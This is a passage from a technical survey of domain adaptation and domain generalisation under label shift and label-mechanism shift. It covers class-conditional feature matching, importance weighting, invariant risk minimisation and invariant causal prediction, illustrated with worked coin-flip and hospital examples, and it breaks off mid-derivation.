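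The guarantee applies only if a developer finds a suitable Z. Like Gong and colleagues, Tachet des Combes and colleagues match the target's P(Z) to a reweighted version of the source's, in which each source example with label y is weighted by w_y. Generalised label shift implies that these two distributions are equal. Their method, IWDAN, adds the weights to DANN and updates them after every pass through the data.

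On transfers between two collections of handwritten digits, DANN averaged 93.2% accuracy and IWDAN 94.9% with the original data. Discarding 70% of the source examples in half of the classes lowered DANN to 83.2%, and IWDAN beat it by 9.3 points. A version of DANN that used the true weights only for matching scored 94.4%, while one that used them only in the classification loss scored 84.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from no longer forcing the class frequencies to agree. All of these figures are the best target accuracy at any point in training, which a developer without target labels could not identify.

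Matching the reweighted feature distributions does not guarantee generalised label shift. To prove that it holds, Tachet des Combes and colleagues also assume that the features separate the classes into distinct regions and that each class occupies the same region in both domains. The one-number example of Zhao and colleagues, in which matching P(Z) reversed the classes, shows what can happen when the classes do not keep the same regions. Half of the examples in each domain belong to each class, so the true weights are both 1. A perfect source classifier predicts each class half of the time in the target, so the estimated weights are also both 1. The reweighted features match exactly and the weights are correct, but every target prediction is wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also show that if the source error is zero and the features match under some set of weights, the estimation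 method returns those weights, whether or not they are the true ones.

### Matching and reweighting are both necessary

Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, show that a representation cannot correct label shift by itself. A function of the input leaves P(Y) unchanged, so it cannot make the joint distribution of Z and Y the same in two domains where P(Y) differs. They also show that P(Z) and P(Z|Y) cannot both match under label shift, except in the linearly dependent case that Gong and colleagues call trivial. Adding marginal matching to class-conditional matching therefore imposes incompatible constraints on the features.

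This is a criticism of matching without reweighting. For a classifier with a loss between 0 and M, Luo and Ren prove that

|ε_s^w − ε_t| ≤ 2M [ TV(P_s^w(Y), P_t(Y)) + E_y TV(P_s(Z|y), P_t(Z|y)) ]

where ε_s^w is the expected loss on the reweighted source and ε_t is the expected loss in the target. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The expectation averages over the classes, using the frequencies of either the reweighted source or the target. The weights control the first term and the representation controls the second. If both are zero, the reweighted source and the target have the same joint distribution of Z and Y, and the best classifier from Z is the same in both.

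Correcting generalised label shift can still fall short in two ways. First, if the classes overlap in Z, any classifier using only Z will make errors, as Luo and Ren also prove. A classifier using the full input X might avoid some of them, because matching can discard informative features whose class distributions differ between domains. The resulting predictor is then optimal given Z but not given X. Second, the correction requires the true weights and exact matching, but in practice the weights are estimated and the matching is approximate.

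### The importance-weighted conditional invariant penalty

The method of Tachet des Combes and colleagues learns its representation from one source and an unlabelled target. Wu and colleagues point out that no one knows how to make this method find conditionally invariant components reliably. With several labelled sources, a developer can look for such components before using the target. Wu and colleagues do this with a three-step method called the importance-weighted conditional invariant penalty (IW-CIP).

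1. Train a classifier on the labelled sources with the conditional invariant penalty (CIP), which matches P(Z|Y) across them.
2. Measure the classifier's confusion matrix in each source and its prediction frequencies in the target, and solve for each source's weights.
3. Train a new representation and classifier with the same penalty, counting each source example w_y times in the classification loss.

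For any classifier g on a representation φ, they bound the target error by

R_T ≤ R̄(ŵ) + (1/M) Σ_m max_y |w_y^(m) − ŵ_y^(m)| + Ψ

R̄(ŵ) is the average weighted error over the M sources, and the second term is the error in the estimated weights. Ψ is the largest difference between the target and any source in how often a classifier of the same type as g predicts a given class for examples of the same true class. Ψ affects the result twice, because failures of invariance in the first step also distort the estimated weights. A developer can't compute Ψ without target labels, so they can use the bound to understand when IW-CIP should work, but not to confirm that it has worked in a particular hospital.

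Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two classes, each making up half of the source examples. The first simulation had 11 sources and 9 features. The averages of six features changed from domain to domain, with particularly large changes in the target, while the other three features were invariant, meaning they kept the same distribution within each class. Class 1 made up only 10% of the target. The second simulation had 18 features and a target with 30% in class 1. Six features had changing averages, six were invariant, and six were label-flipping between the target and the source most similar to it. In a third simulation, every feature changed between domains, but the class frequencies stayed the same.

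The table gives the average target accuracy in per cent over ten datasets. DIP matches marginal distributions between one source and the target, and JointDIP is the version that uses conditionally invariant components to guide the matching. IW marks methods that use estimated class weights.

| Method | Moving averages and label shift | The same, with label-flipping features | Moving averages only, no invariant features |
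|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all sources | 58.6 | 78.9 | 54.4 |
| IW ordinary training | 54.1 | 79.2 | 52.4 |
| CIP | 75.7 | 82.1 | 55.9 |
| IW-CIP | 90.4 | 83.8 | 54.0 |
| DIP | 62.0 | 35.3 | 87.6 |
| IW-DIP | 92.1 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| JointDIP | 70.6 | 82.8 | 86.8 |
| IW-JointDIP | 90.0 | 85.1 | 68.0 |
| Training on labelled target data | 92.9 | 96.9 | 89.0 |
| Always predicting the more common class | 90 | 70 | 50 |

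In the first simulation, the three weighted methods that use invariant components reached at least 90%, and no other method without target labels exceeded 76%. Weighting without invariant features failed, which fits the theory, since the confusion matrix isn't valid in the target if P(Ŷ|Y) has changed. But a classifier that always predicted class 0 would also have scored 90%, and IW-CIP appears to have predicted class 0 almost every time. It scored only 50.3% in the sources, where half of the examples belong to each class. Predicting class 0 is close to the best IW-CIP could do, because under the simulation's settings the best possible classifier using only the three invariant features would score about 90.8% in the target. IW-DIP could also use the moving features, and it scored within a point of a classifier trained on labelled target data.

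The second simulation is a better test because always predicting class 0 scores only 70%. Weighting raised CIP's accuracy from 82.1% to 83.8%. The simulation's settings imply that no classifier using only the invariant features can score above about 84.4%, so IW-CIP achieved most of the gain possible with those features. Training on labelled target data gave 96.9%, so most of the remaining gap comes from features that the penalty discards. IW-DIP did worse than always predicting class 0 because it used the label-flipping features. IW-JointDIP was the most accurate method that didn't use target labels.

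In the third simulation, the correction reduced the accuracy of DIP from 87.6% to 54.3%. The true weights were all 1, but the method estimated them with a classifier whose features were not invariant.

The gains were smaller on photographs of faces, where the task was to detect a smile. In one test, half of the people in each source were smiling, compared with 75% in the target, and the association between smiling and colour photographs also varied. Weighting raised CIP from 88.3% to 90.3% and DIP from 93.5% to 94.8%. Ordinary training on the source most like the target scored 94.1%, higher than IW-CIP.

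### Domain generalisation without the weights

In domain generalisation there are no target inputs, so there is no μ from which to estimate w. Tachet des Combes and colleagues left this setting to future work. Perfect matching is still useful, because a shadow then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by the same factor in every hospital (nine in the example). If the developers supply this factor, a hospital that knows its own pneumonia rate can work out the probabilities itself.

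If the model must predict without that information, it can aim for the same error rate in every class. The rule in the pneumonia example does this and is wrong for 10% of patients, whatever the class frequencies. No other rule based on Z has a lower worst-case error rate. But its excess risk is almost 10 percentage points where pneumonia is very rare, because a hospital that knew this could predict "healthy" for everyone and make almost no errors.

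The earlier *Domain Generalization under Conditional and Label Shifts via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) matches P(Z|Y) across the sources and then applies the same correction as above, multiplying the classifier's probabilities by each domain's class frequencies divided by the pooled frequencies. A domain's class frequencies can be counted in the sources, which are labeled, but must be guessed in an unseen target. Liu and colleagues derive the correction by assuming that P(Z) and P(Z|Y) both match across domains, which Luo and Ren later showed to be impossible under label shift for features that distinguish the classes. The correction does not need P(Z) to match if the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

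Work from 2026 tries to limit the damage from unknown class frequencies. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, allow both P(Y) and P(X|Y) to change. They hold out one source domain i, treat it as the target, and bound its expected loss by

R_i ≤ R_−i + Σ_c |π_i(c) − π_−i(c)| R_−i,c + L Σ_c π_i(c) W(P_i,c, P_−i,c)

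The subscript −i stands for the other sources combined. R_−i,c is their expected loss on class c, and π(c) is the frequency of that class. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one feature distribution would have to move to become the other, and L limits how fast the loss can change with the features. The middle term accounts for differences in class frequencies. Training cannot change those frequencies, but it can reduce the class losses they are multiplied by.

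The method based on this bound, RC-ALIGN, repeatedly holds out a different source and updates the model on the remaining ones. The update uses a classification loss and a second loss that pulls each example towards the average features of its class in other domains. RC-ALIGN then checks that the update also helps on the held-out source. Yeom and colleagues report state-of-the-art accuracy on standard datasets and on ones with many rare classes. The theoretical support for the second loss is weaker, because the bound that includes it also contains the diameter of the feature space as a constant, so reducing the loss to zero would not reduce the bound to the source error. Even the original bound is loose in the pneumonia example. For a source with 50% pneumonia and a target with 5%, it guarantees only that the error rate is at most 19%, while the actual rate is 10% and the lowest possible rate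 is 5%.

*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (Cao, Liu and Chen, 2026) avoids marginal matching because this can align pneumonia in one hospital with an enlarged heart in another if each is the most common disease at its hospital. The paper's bound on the target error includes the difference in P(Y|X) between domains and the share of examples close to the boundary between classes. Its method pushes examples of different classes apart, giving extra weight to those easy to confuse, and aligns the average prediction for each class across domains.

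Separating the classes makes the model less sensitive to their frequencies, since a patient whose features leave little doubt about the diagnosis gets the same prediction in almost any domain. If the classes overlap, the correct probabilities for the same features depend on the class frequencies, so it is harder to justify making predictions consistent across domains.

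## Why a source-fitted predictor is optimal only where the label mechanism is shared

Correcting for class frequencies works when each class has the same feature distribution in the target as in the sources. It does not help if one clinic labels blood pressure as high from 140 and another from 130, because adjusting the proportion of ill patients does not change either clinic's cut-off. The effect of such a difference is easiest to see by starting from a case where training on the sources is enough and then removing one assumption.

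### When source training is enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that a predictor fitted to one domain can be optimal in others. In their model, P(X|X_c, X_n) and P(Y|X_c) are the same in every domain, and only the joint distribution of the causal features X_c and the non-causal features X_n varies.

They call a predictor causal-invariant if it gives the same output for any two inputs with the same X_c, however much X_n differs. For example, it must give the same class probabilities for a cow on grass and the same cow on sand. This is equivalent to using only X_c, so we can write the predictor as q(y|x_c). It has the lowest possible log loss in the target under three conditions:

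1. It minimises the log loss in the source, over all parameters and architectures.
2. It is causal-invariant.
3. Every value of X_c that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.

The proof is short. The log loss of a causal-invariant predictor in domain d is

R_d(q) = Σ_{x_c} P_d(x_c) Σ_y P(y|x_c) [−log q(y|x_c)]

The non-causal features have dropped out. The inner sum has no domain index, and by Gibbs' inequality it is smallest when q(y|x_c) = P(y|x_c). A predictor that minimises the source loss must therefore equal the label mechanism at every x_c that occurs in the source. The target weights these inner sums differently, but each is already at its minimum.

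*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a general loss function. Its proof averages the loss over the same P(Y|X_c) in both domains, so the best prediction for each value of the causal features does not change between them.

The theorem covers new backgrounds and new combinations of animal and background, but not new animals. It also assumes that the input reveals X_c. If a blurred image could show either a cow or a dog, a causal-invariant predictor gives one output for that image, so it cannot match the label probabilities of both animals.

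None of the three conditions concerns the label mechanism, because the model already assumes it is shared. Source training recovers the source P(Y|X_c), while the target loss is lowest at the target P(Y|X_c), so the proof needs the two distributions to be the same. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes this equality as a common assumption in work on generalising to unseen distributions.

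### The excess risk from a different mechanism

Now let the mechanisms differ, and write P_s(Y|X_c) for the source and P_t(Y|X_c) for the target. Minimising the source loss still gives q = P_s(Y|X_c). The target log loss of any predictor that uses only X_c splits into two parts:

R_t(q) = E_t[ H(P_t(Y|X_c)) ] + E_t[ KL(P_t(Y|X_c) ‖ q(Y|X_c)) ]

H is the entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains even for someone who knows the target's mechanism. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

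KL(P ‖ q) = Σ_y P(y) log( P(y) / q(y) )

which is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The entropy term is the same for every predictor, so the best choice is q = P_t(Y|X_c). The excess log loss of the source-fitted predictor is therefore

E_t[ KL(P_t(Y|X_c) ‖ P_s(Y|X_c)) ]

This is zero only if the two mechanisms agree wherever the target has patients. More source data cannot reduce it, because the derivation already assumes a perfect fit to the source.

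In the blood pressure example, a rule learned in the clinic with the cut-off of 140 mislabels every patient in the other clinic with a reading from 130 to 139, and no one else. If the other clinic has no such patients, the different cut-offs add no loss. Otherwise, the excess log loss is infinite, because the source-fitted predictor gives zero probability to a label that occurs. A real network's outputs never quite reach zero, so its loss would be large but finite.

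Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about C-DANN, the class-conditional version of adversarial matching. A causal-invariant model that minimises the source loss equals P_s(Y|X_c), so it cannot be optimal in a target where P_t(Y|X_c) differs. They make this point about an anticausal model, in which the label produces X_c and P(X_c|Y) is the same in every domain. There, P(Y|X_c) changes only because the class frequencies change, so a developer who knows the new frequencies can correct the predictor. The formula for the excess loss is the same whatever caused the difference, but this correction depends on P(X_c|Y) staying fixed, and a label-mechanism shift generally changes P(X_c|Y) too.

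### A worked example

Let X_c be a fair coin flip in both domains, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. In the source, the label Y is 1 with probability 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails. The best rule for the source predicts Y = X_c and is wrong 10% of the time. The table shows how this rule and the source-fitted probabilities perform under different target mechanisms. Log loss is in nats (natural logarithms).

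| Probability of label 1 in the target after heads, after tails | Error rate of the source rule | Lowest possible error rate | Excess log loss of the source-fitted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 0.31 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 70% | 30% | 1.03 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 1.76 |

With 0.3 and 0.7, the best target rule is to predict the opposite of X_c. The source rule is wrong 70% of the time, and the excess log loss is

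0.3 log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03

With 0.6 and 0.4, the source rule is still the best, but its probabilities are overconfident. Its total log loss in the target is 0.98 nats, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that ignores the coin and always predicts 0.5.

In every row, heads and tails are equally common, and so are the two labels. Unlabelled target inputs therefore have the same distribution as source inputs. If Z = X_c, then P(Z) already matches across domains, so marginal matching changes nothing. Half of the predictions are positive in both domains, so the label-shift estimator returns weights of 1. These weights are correct, since the class frequencies are the same, but they leave the predictor unchanged.

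A compromise between the domains cannot be optimal in both either. For the source and the target with probabilities 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails, predicting 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails gives the lowest average log loss, but this is still 0.205 nats above the average achieved by using each domain's own optimal predictor. A developer who guessed the target's probabilities could avoid the excess loss on the target, but the source data would provide no evidence for that guess.

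Yang and colleagues' theory depends on the shared mechanism in the same way. They bound the target risk by the source risk multiplied by a factor, plus a term for examples outside the range of the source. The factor is the largest value of P_t(x, y)/P_s(x, y). If the mechanism is shared, this ratio depends only on the inputs, and the factor would be 1 in the coin example. But in the 0.3 and 0.7 target, heads with label 0 has probability 0.35, compared with 0.05 in the source, so the factor is 7. Their risk measures whether the features are both necessary and sufficient for the label, but the same factor also bounds ordinary error rates. Here it allows a target error of up to 7 × 10% = 70%, which is the source rule's actual error. Developers cannot calculate this factor without information about the target's labels.

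### What matching the sources implies about the target

Bayes' rule connects this result to class-conditional matching, because P(Z|Y) and P(Y) together determine P(Y|Z). If both are the same in the source and the target, P(Y|Z) must be the same too. So if a shift in the label mechanism changes P(Y|Z) while P(Y) stays the same, the source and target cannot have the same P(Z|Y) for every class.

Matching the sources does not reveal this. Suppose three source hospitals all have the 0.9 and 0.1 mechanism and the model uses Z = X_c. Among patients with label 1, the share with Z = 1 is 0.9 in every source. The matching penalty is zero and the classification loss is at its minimum, so training has succeeded. In the target, which has the 0.3 and 0.7 mechanism, that share is 0.3 and the model is wrong for 70% of patients.

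*Trade-off Between Reconstruction Loss and Feature Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) measures the discrepancy between two domains by a divergence between their joint distributions of Y and Z. With KL divergence, the discrepancy in this example is 0 between any two sources and 1.03 between the target and each source. The 1.03 equals the excess log loss because P(Z) is the same in every domain.

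The theorem of Tachet des Combes and colleagues would limit the sum of the source and target error rates to 20% here, but the actual sum is 80%. The theorem doesn't apply because it requires P(Z|Y) to match between the source and the target.

The conclusion also depends on the equal class frequencies. If P(Y) differs, as in label shift, P(Z|Y) can match while P(Y|Z) changes. For two classes, the odds of label 1 then change by the same factor at every value of Z, so P(Z|Y) still cannot match if a change in the mechanism alters the odds by different factors. In the coin example, going from 0.9 to 0.3 divides the odds after heads by 21, while going from 0.1 to 0.7 multiplies the odds after tails by 21, so a change in class frequencies could not produce both.

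A representation can still match the target if it discards the information that reveals the shift. In the coin example, a constant Z does this, and the resulting predictor always outputs 0.5. Its excess log loss in the 0.3 and 0.7 target is only 0.08 nats, compared with 1.03 for the predictor that uses X_c, because the relation between X_c and the label has reversed. The constant predictor is still worse than one that uses the target's mechanism, and the three sources all agree, so they give no reason to ignore X_c.

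A representation can also be informative about the label without the source classifier predicting well from it. Nguyen and colleagues aim for features with high mutual information with the label in the unseen domain, and they judge a representation by the best classifier for that domain. But domain generalisation has to learn both the representation and the classifier from the sources. In the target with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, X_c has the same mutual information with the label as in the source, 0.37 nats, but the source rule is wrong 90% of the time.

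### Sources that disagree

Developers may notice a problem if the mechanism already varies among the sources. Suppose that in hospital A, label 1 has probability 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, while in hospital B these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The coin is fair in both hospitals, and each supplies the same amount of data.

Ordinary training on the pooled data learns the averages, 0.75 and 0.25. These probabilities are wrong in both hospitals, but the resulting rule, Y = X_c, has the lowest possible error rate in both.

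Exact class-conditional matching discards this rule. A deterministic function of X_c either keeps heads and tails apart or merges them. If it keeps them apart, 90% of the positive cases in A have the heads value, compared with 60% in B, so the distributions do not match. The representation must therefore be constant. Adding the same random noise in both hospitals does not help. If K_1 and K_0 are the distributions of Z after heads and tails, matching the positive cases requires

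0.9 K_1 + 0.1 K_0 = 0.6 K_1 + 0.4 K_0

which simplifies to K_1 = K_0.

The network can avoid this result if the image shows which hospital it came from, as the NIH and Mount Sinai images did. It can then set Z equal to X_c for every patient except a random 37.5% of those in hospital A, for whom it reverses the value. A deterministic network could use irrelevant detail in the image as its source of randomness. The share of positive cases with Z = 1 in A becomes 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.6, which matches B. The match is exact and Z is still informative, but the model now makes as many errors in A as in B.

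| Predictor | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Excess log loss in A | Excess log loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 10% | 40% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Exact matching on X_c | 50% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Exact matching with extra noise in A | 40% | 40% | 0.35 | 0 |

In the table, exact matching on X_c has slightly better log loss than pooling in B, where the coin gives little information about the label, but its other results are much worse.

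Discarding X_c would make sense if the target's mechanism could be very different. For example, in the 0.3 and 0.7 target, the pooled rule is wrong 70% of the time and the constant predictor 50%. The difference between A and B is evidence that the mechanism varies, but the relation has the same direction in both hospitals. The matching penalty does not use that information and penalises any difference in P(Z|Y), whether or not the best decision changes.

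In practice, networks rarely match class-conditional distributions exactly, and they can easily reduce some penalties without losing the feature. For example, the simplest MMD compares mean features. If Z = cX_c, the class means in A and B differ by 0.3c, so the squared distance is 0.09c². A network can make this arbitrarily small by shrinking c, while the classifier compensates with a larger weight. Developers therefore cannot assume that a small penalty means the model has removed the unstable feature.

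### Decisions that survive a shift

The coin example with 0.6 and 0.4 points to a limit of the argument. For two classes, the excess error rate of the source rule is

E_t[ |2P_t(Y=1|X_c) − 1| · D(X_c) ]

where D(X_c) is 1 if the two mechanisms favour different labels at X_c, and 0 otherwise. A shift has no effect on the error rate if the more probable label stays the same everywhere. The statement by Zhang and colleagues that optimal generalisation is impossible when P(Y|X_c) changes therefore holds for the log loss, which they use, but not for every loss.

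When the labels are nearly certain in the source, their probabilities can shift a lot without changing the best answer. For example, a source probability of 0.99 can fall to 0.51 in the target. A much smaller shift can change the best answer when the source probabilities are close to 0.5.

The loss caused by the shift also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed illness has a loss of 4 and an unnecessary test has a loss of 1, testing is worthwhile when the probability of illness is above 0.2. A doctor using the source-fitted probabilities would test patients with heads (0.9) but not those with tails (0.1). If the target's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, everyone should be tested. Leaving a patient with tails untested has an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 0.6 for testing. Half of the patients have tails, so the average excess loss is 0.5 per patient. If both mistakes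 were equally bad, the same shift would cause no excess loss.

Numerical labels allow a similar exception. With squared loss, the best prediction is the average label given the causes, so changing the noise around that average leaves the best prediction unchanged. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) requires E[Y|causes of Y] to stay the same across the domains to which its method should generalise, but lets the variance of Y given its causes vary within a finite range. It excludes arbitrary changes to how the causes produce Y because these make prediction impossible. For a binary label, the average given X_c is P(Y=1|X_c), which determines the label's whole distribution given X_c, so this exception does not permit any label-mechanism shift.

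### Information in non-causal features

The predictors compared so far use only X_c. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, omitting X_n does not make predictions worse within a single domain, because X_n provides no further information about the label once X_c is known. Across several domains, however, X_n can show which mechanism applies.

A predictor that identifies the hospital can output 0.9 after heads in hospital A and 0.6 after heads in hospital B. It is optimal in both, unlike the pooled predictor. Identifying the hospital helps in a third hospital only if the input also indicates how that hospital assigns labels. For example, hospitals that follow the same guideline might use the same reporting template.

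If so, we could treat the guideline as another cause of the label and include it in X_c. The mechanism P(Y|X_c) would then be the same everywhere, and the theorem would apply again. The problem would then be with the third condition, because a guideline that no source hospital follows is a value of X_c that does not occur in the source.

Inputs can also contain effects of the label. In Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, the following example has two causes, X_1 and X_2, and one effect, X_3:

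Y = aX_1 + X_2 + N_Y

X_3 = Y + X_1 + N_3

X_1, X_2 and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficient a is part of the label mechanism and varies between domains. Suppose a is 1 in the source and −1 in the target. A predictor fitted on the source using only the causes learns X_1 + X_2, and its expected squared error rises from 1 in the source to 5 in the target.

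The best predictor from all three inputs is

E[Y|X] = ½(a − 1)X_1 + ½X_2 + ½X_3

The predictor that uses both X_2 and X_3 becomes ½X_2 + ½X_3 when fitted to the source. Its expected squared error in the target is only 1.5, even though X_3 is a non-causal feature. X_3 helps because it reflects the label produced by the new mechanism. Restricting a model to causal features can therefore make it more vulnerable to a label-mechanism shift.

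The source-fitted predictor is still not optimal, since the lowest possible error in the target is 0.5. Unlabelled target inputs can close this gap. Regressing X_3 on X_1 and X_2 gives (1 + a)X_1 + X_2, which reveals a without any labels. Du and Xiang use this to write the best predictor with coefficients that are the same in every domain:

E[Y|X] = ½E[X_3|X_1, X_2] − X_1 + ½X_3

This needs data from the target, so it is domain adaptation. At least one input must also be an effect of the label, and the formula here requires X_3 to respond to Y in the same way in every domain. For example, the diagnosis a radiologist records can't affect an X-ray taken beforehand, but it might affect the patient's later prescriptions.

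### Matching P(Y|Z) instead

If optimal prediction requires P(Y|Z) to be the same in both domains, a natural alternative is to match P(Y|Z) directly, as invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimisation do.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced the first method for data with known variables, such as the activity levels of genes.

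1. For each subset of the input variables, test whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in every source.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Keep the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

If the true direct causes satisfy the invariance condition, the probability that the method selects only direct causes is at least a chosen level, such as 95%. In the basic linear version, the condition is that the equation for Y has the same coefficients and noise distribution in every source. Peters and colleagues show that the direct causes satisfy it if the sources differ through changes to other variables, not to Y's own mechanism.

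Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) extends the idea to learned features. It searches for a representation Z on which a single classifier is optimal in every source. With the log loss, this means P(Y|Z) is the same in all sources wherever their features overlap. The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues instead add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. The penalty is large if changing the scale of the classifier's output would reduce the loss in any source.

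When the class frequencies are equal across domains, matching P(Z|Y) guarantees the same P(Y|Z), but having the same P(Y|Z) does not guarantee that P(Z|Y) matches. Suppose Z has three values, for which the probability of label 1 (positive) is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at each of two hospitals. The values occur in 40%, 20% and 40% of patients at one hospital, and in 10%, 80% and 10% at the other. Half of the patients at each hospital are positive. This representation can satisfy IRM but violates class-conditional matching, because the middle value accounts for 20% of the positive cases at the first hospital and 80% at the second.

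Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured images of handwritten digits. They labelled digits below 5 as 0 and the rest as 1, then flipped the label at random for 25% of the images. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one source, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the target. An ordinary network scored 87.4% in the sources but 17.1% in the target because it relied mainly on colour. IRM scored 70.8% in the sources and 66.9% in the target. A network given only grey images scored 73.0% in the target, and the best possible score from the digit alone is 75%.

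In this test, the relation between the digit and the label is the same in all three domains. The label frequencies and the distribution of digits are also the same, so according to the paper, class-conditional matching could in principle do as well as IRM here. If 75% of the target labels had been reversed instead of 25%, the best digit-based predictor for the sources would have scored 25% on the target. Neither method could have detected this change from the sources.

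The coin example gives the same result. If every source has the 0.9 and 0.1 mechanism, Z = X_c satisfies the IRM condition exactly, but the predictor is still wrong 70% of the time in the 0.3 and 0.7 target. Invariant causal prediction would not select X_c here because the sources are identical, so the empty set of variables also passes its test. If the share of heads varied between sources, the method would select X_c given enough data, and a predictor based on X_c would still fail in the same target.

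With hospitals A and B, both methods behave much like exact matching. P(Y|X_c) differs between the hospitals, so the subset containing X_c fails the invariance test. The empty set passes because half of the labels are positive in both. IRM with the log loss also keeps only a constant representation. IRM could do better with another loss, because its definition only requires a classifier that is optimal under the chosen loss. Predicting Y = X_c is optimal in both hospitals under the 0-1 loss, so X_c would qualify. But this advantage is hard to use because gradient-based training needs a smooth loss such as the log loss.

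Peters and colleagues also propose a weaker test for cases where a few sources might have a different mechanism for Y. A subset passes if the sources agree after leaving out at most V of them, a number the researcher chooses. With ten hospitals and V = 1, one hospital with unusual labels would not disqualify X_c. This protects the search for causes from a few bad sources, but it doesn't help if the target is the unusual hospital. In gene-knockout experiments, researchers know whether they intervened on the gene they want to predict, but developers may have no comparable record of how a hospital's labelling differs.

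Whether the shared-mechanism assumption is reasonable depends on where the labels come from. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a conversation in which one student argues to another that most image classification is causal, because the model predicts labels that people assigned after looking at the image. If the labelling process is nearly deterministic and the same everywhere, P(Y|X) is stable. This is plausible for photographs of cows and camels, on which most people agree, but much less plausible for chest X-rays, given how much the groups that Cohen and colleagues compared disagreed about the same images.

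## Failures of class-conditional matching when the label mechanism is stable

Class-conditional matching can fail even if every domain has the same label mechanism. The distribution of the causal features within a class depends on both the mechanism and how common those features are overall, and how common they are can vary between domains.

### A change in P(X_c) alone

Suppose two sources share the 0.9 and 0.1 mechanism of the coin example, but X_c = 1 for 50% of examples in the first and 80% in the second. The best prediction at each value of X_c is the same in both. Among examples with label 1, the share with X_c = 1 is

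0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90 in the first source

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.97 in the second

Among examples with label 0, the share with X_c = 1 rises from 0.10 in the first source to 0.31 in the second. The representation Z = X_c therefore violates the matching condition, and a function of X_c satisfies it exactly only if it is constant. The best predictions from a constant Z are wrong for 50% of examples in the first source and 26% in the second. Predicting Y = X_c is wrong for 10% in both.

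Bayes' rule shows how general the problem is:

P_d(x_c|y) = P(y|x_c) P_d(x_c) / P_d(y)

When P(y | x_c) is the same in two domains, P(x_c | y) matches only if P_1(x_c)/P_2(x_c) equals P_1(y)/P_2(y) for every possible pair of x_c and y. With two classes, if some value of X_c can have either label, P_1(y)/P_2(y) must be the same for both labels. That ratio must be 1 because the class frequencies add up to 1 in each domain, so P(X_c) must also be the same in both domains. Arjovsky and colleagues show the limits of conditional matching with a case in which only the input distribution varies and the labels contain random errors.

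The advantage Zhang and colleagues see in C-DANN over DANN is therefore limited. C-DANN tolerates changes in P(X_c) that come from the class frequencies, but not changes in the mix of cases within a class, for example when a referral hospital's pneumonia patients have more advanced disease.

### A counterexample with perfect matching

The wrong features can also satisfy the matching condition. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) gives an example with two inputs, x_1 = x_c + α and x_2 = α. In every domain, the label is 1 if x_c is at least 0. The offset α is constant within each domain but differs between domains. Within each class, x_c is spread evenly over the range in the table.

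| Domain | α | x_c, label 1 | x_c, label 0 | x_1, label 1 | x_1, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Source 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Target | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

In the sources, the difference in α exactly cancels the difference in x_c, so the representation Z = x_1 has the same distribution within each class across sources. Predicting label 1 when x_1 is at least 1.5 is correct for every source example. In the target, the same rule is correct for all examples with label 0 but only a quarter of those with label 1, so its accuracy is 62.5%. Any cut-off between 1 and 2 also classifies every source example correctly, but target accuracy ranges from 75% to 50% depending on which cut-off training finds.

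The representation x_1 − x_2 recovers x_c and scores 100% in all three domains, but it violates the matching condition because x_c has different distributions in the two sources. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that class-conditional matching is the wrong objective when P(X_c|Y) varies. In the same example, however, the sign of x_1 − x_2 equals the label, so it satisfies the condition exactly and predicts correctly in all three domains. Both this representation and x_1 have zero matching penalty and allow perfect source accuracy, so the training objective does not favour the one that works in all three domains.

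The failure occurs only when the target does not match the sources. If it did match, a classifier with no source errors would have no target errors either. A model can easily match the sources alone, as Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues show in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*. They gave each domain its own random colour code for handwritten digits. Every algorithm, including ordinary training, produced features that did not reveal which source an image came from, but the features of unseen domains usually remained distinguishable, and the error rate on an unseen domain was usually above 80%. In one exception, a penalty on the statistical dependence between features and domain made the features match everywhere when set to the right strength, and the error rate fell to 9%, the same as in the sources.

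### When matching selects the causal features

Mahajan and colleagues also give conditions for success. Their Proposition 1 assumes that P(X_c|Y) is the same in every domain, and its proof assumes that X_c determines the label without noise. Class-conditional matching then gives a representation that satisfies

H(D|X_c) = H(D|Z, X_c)

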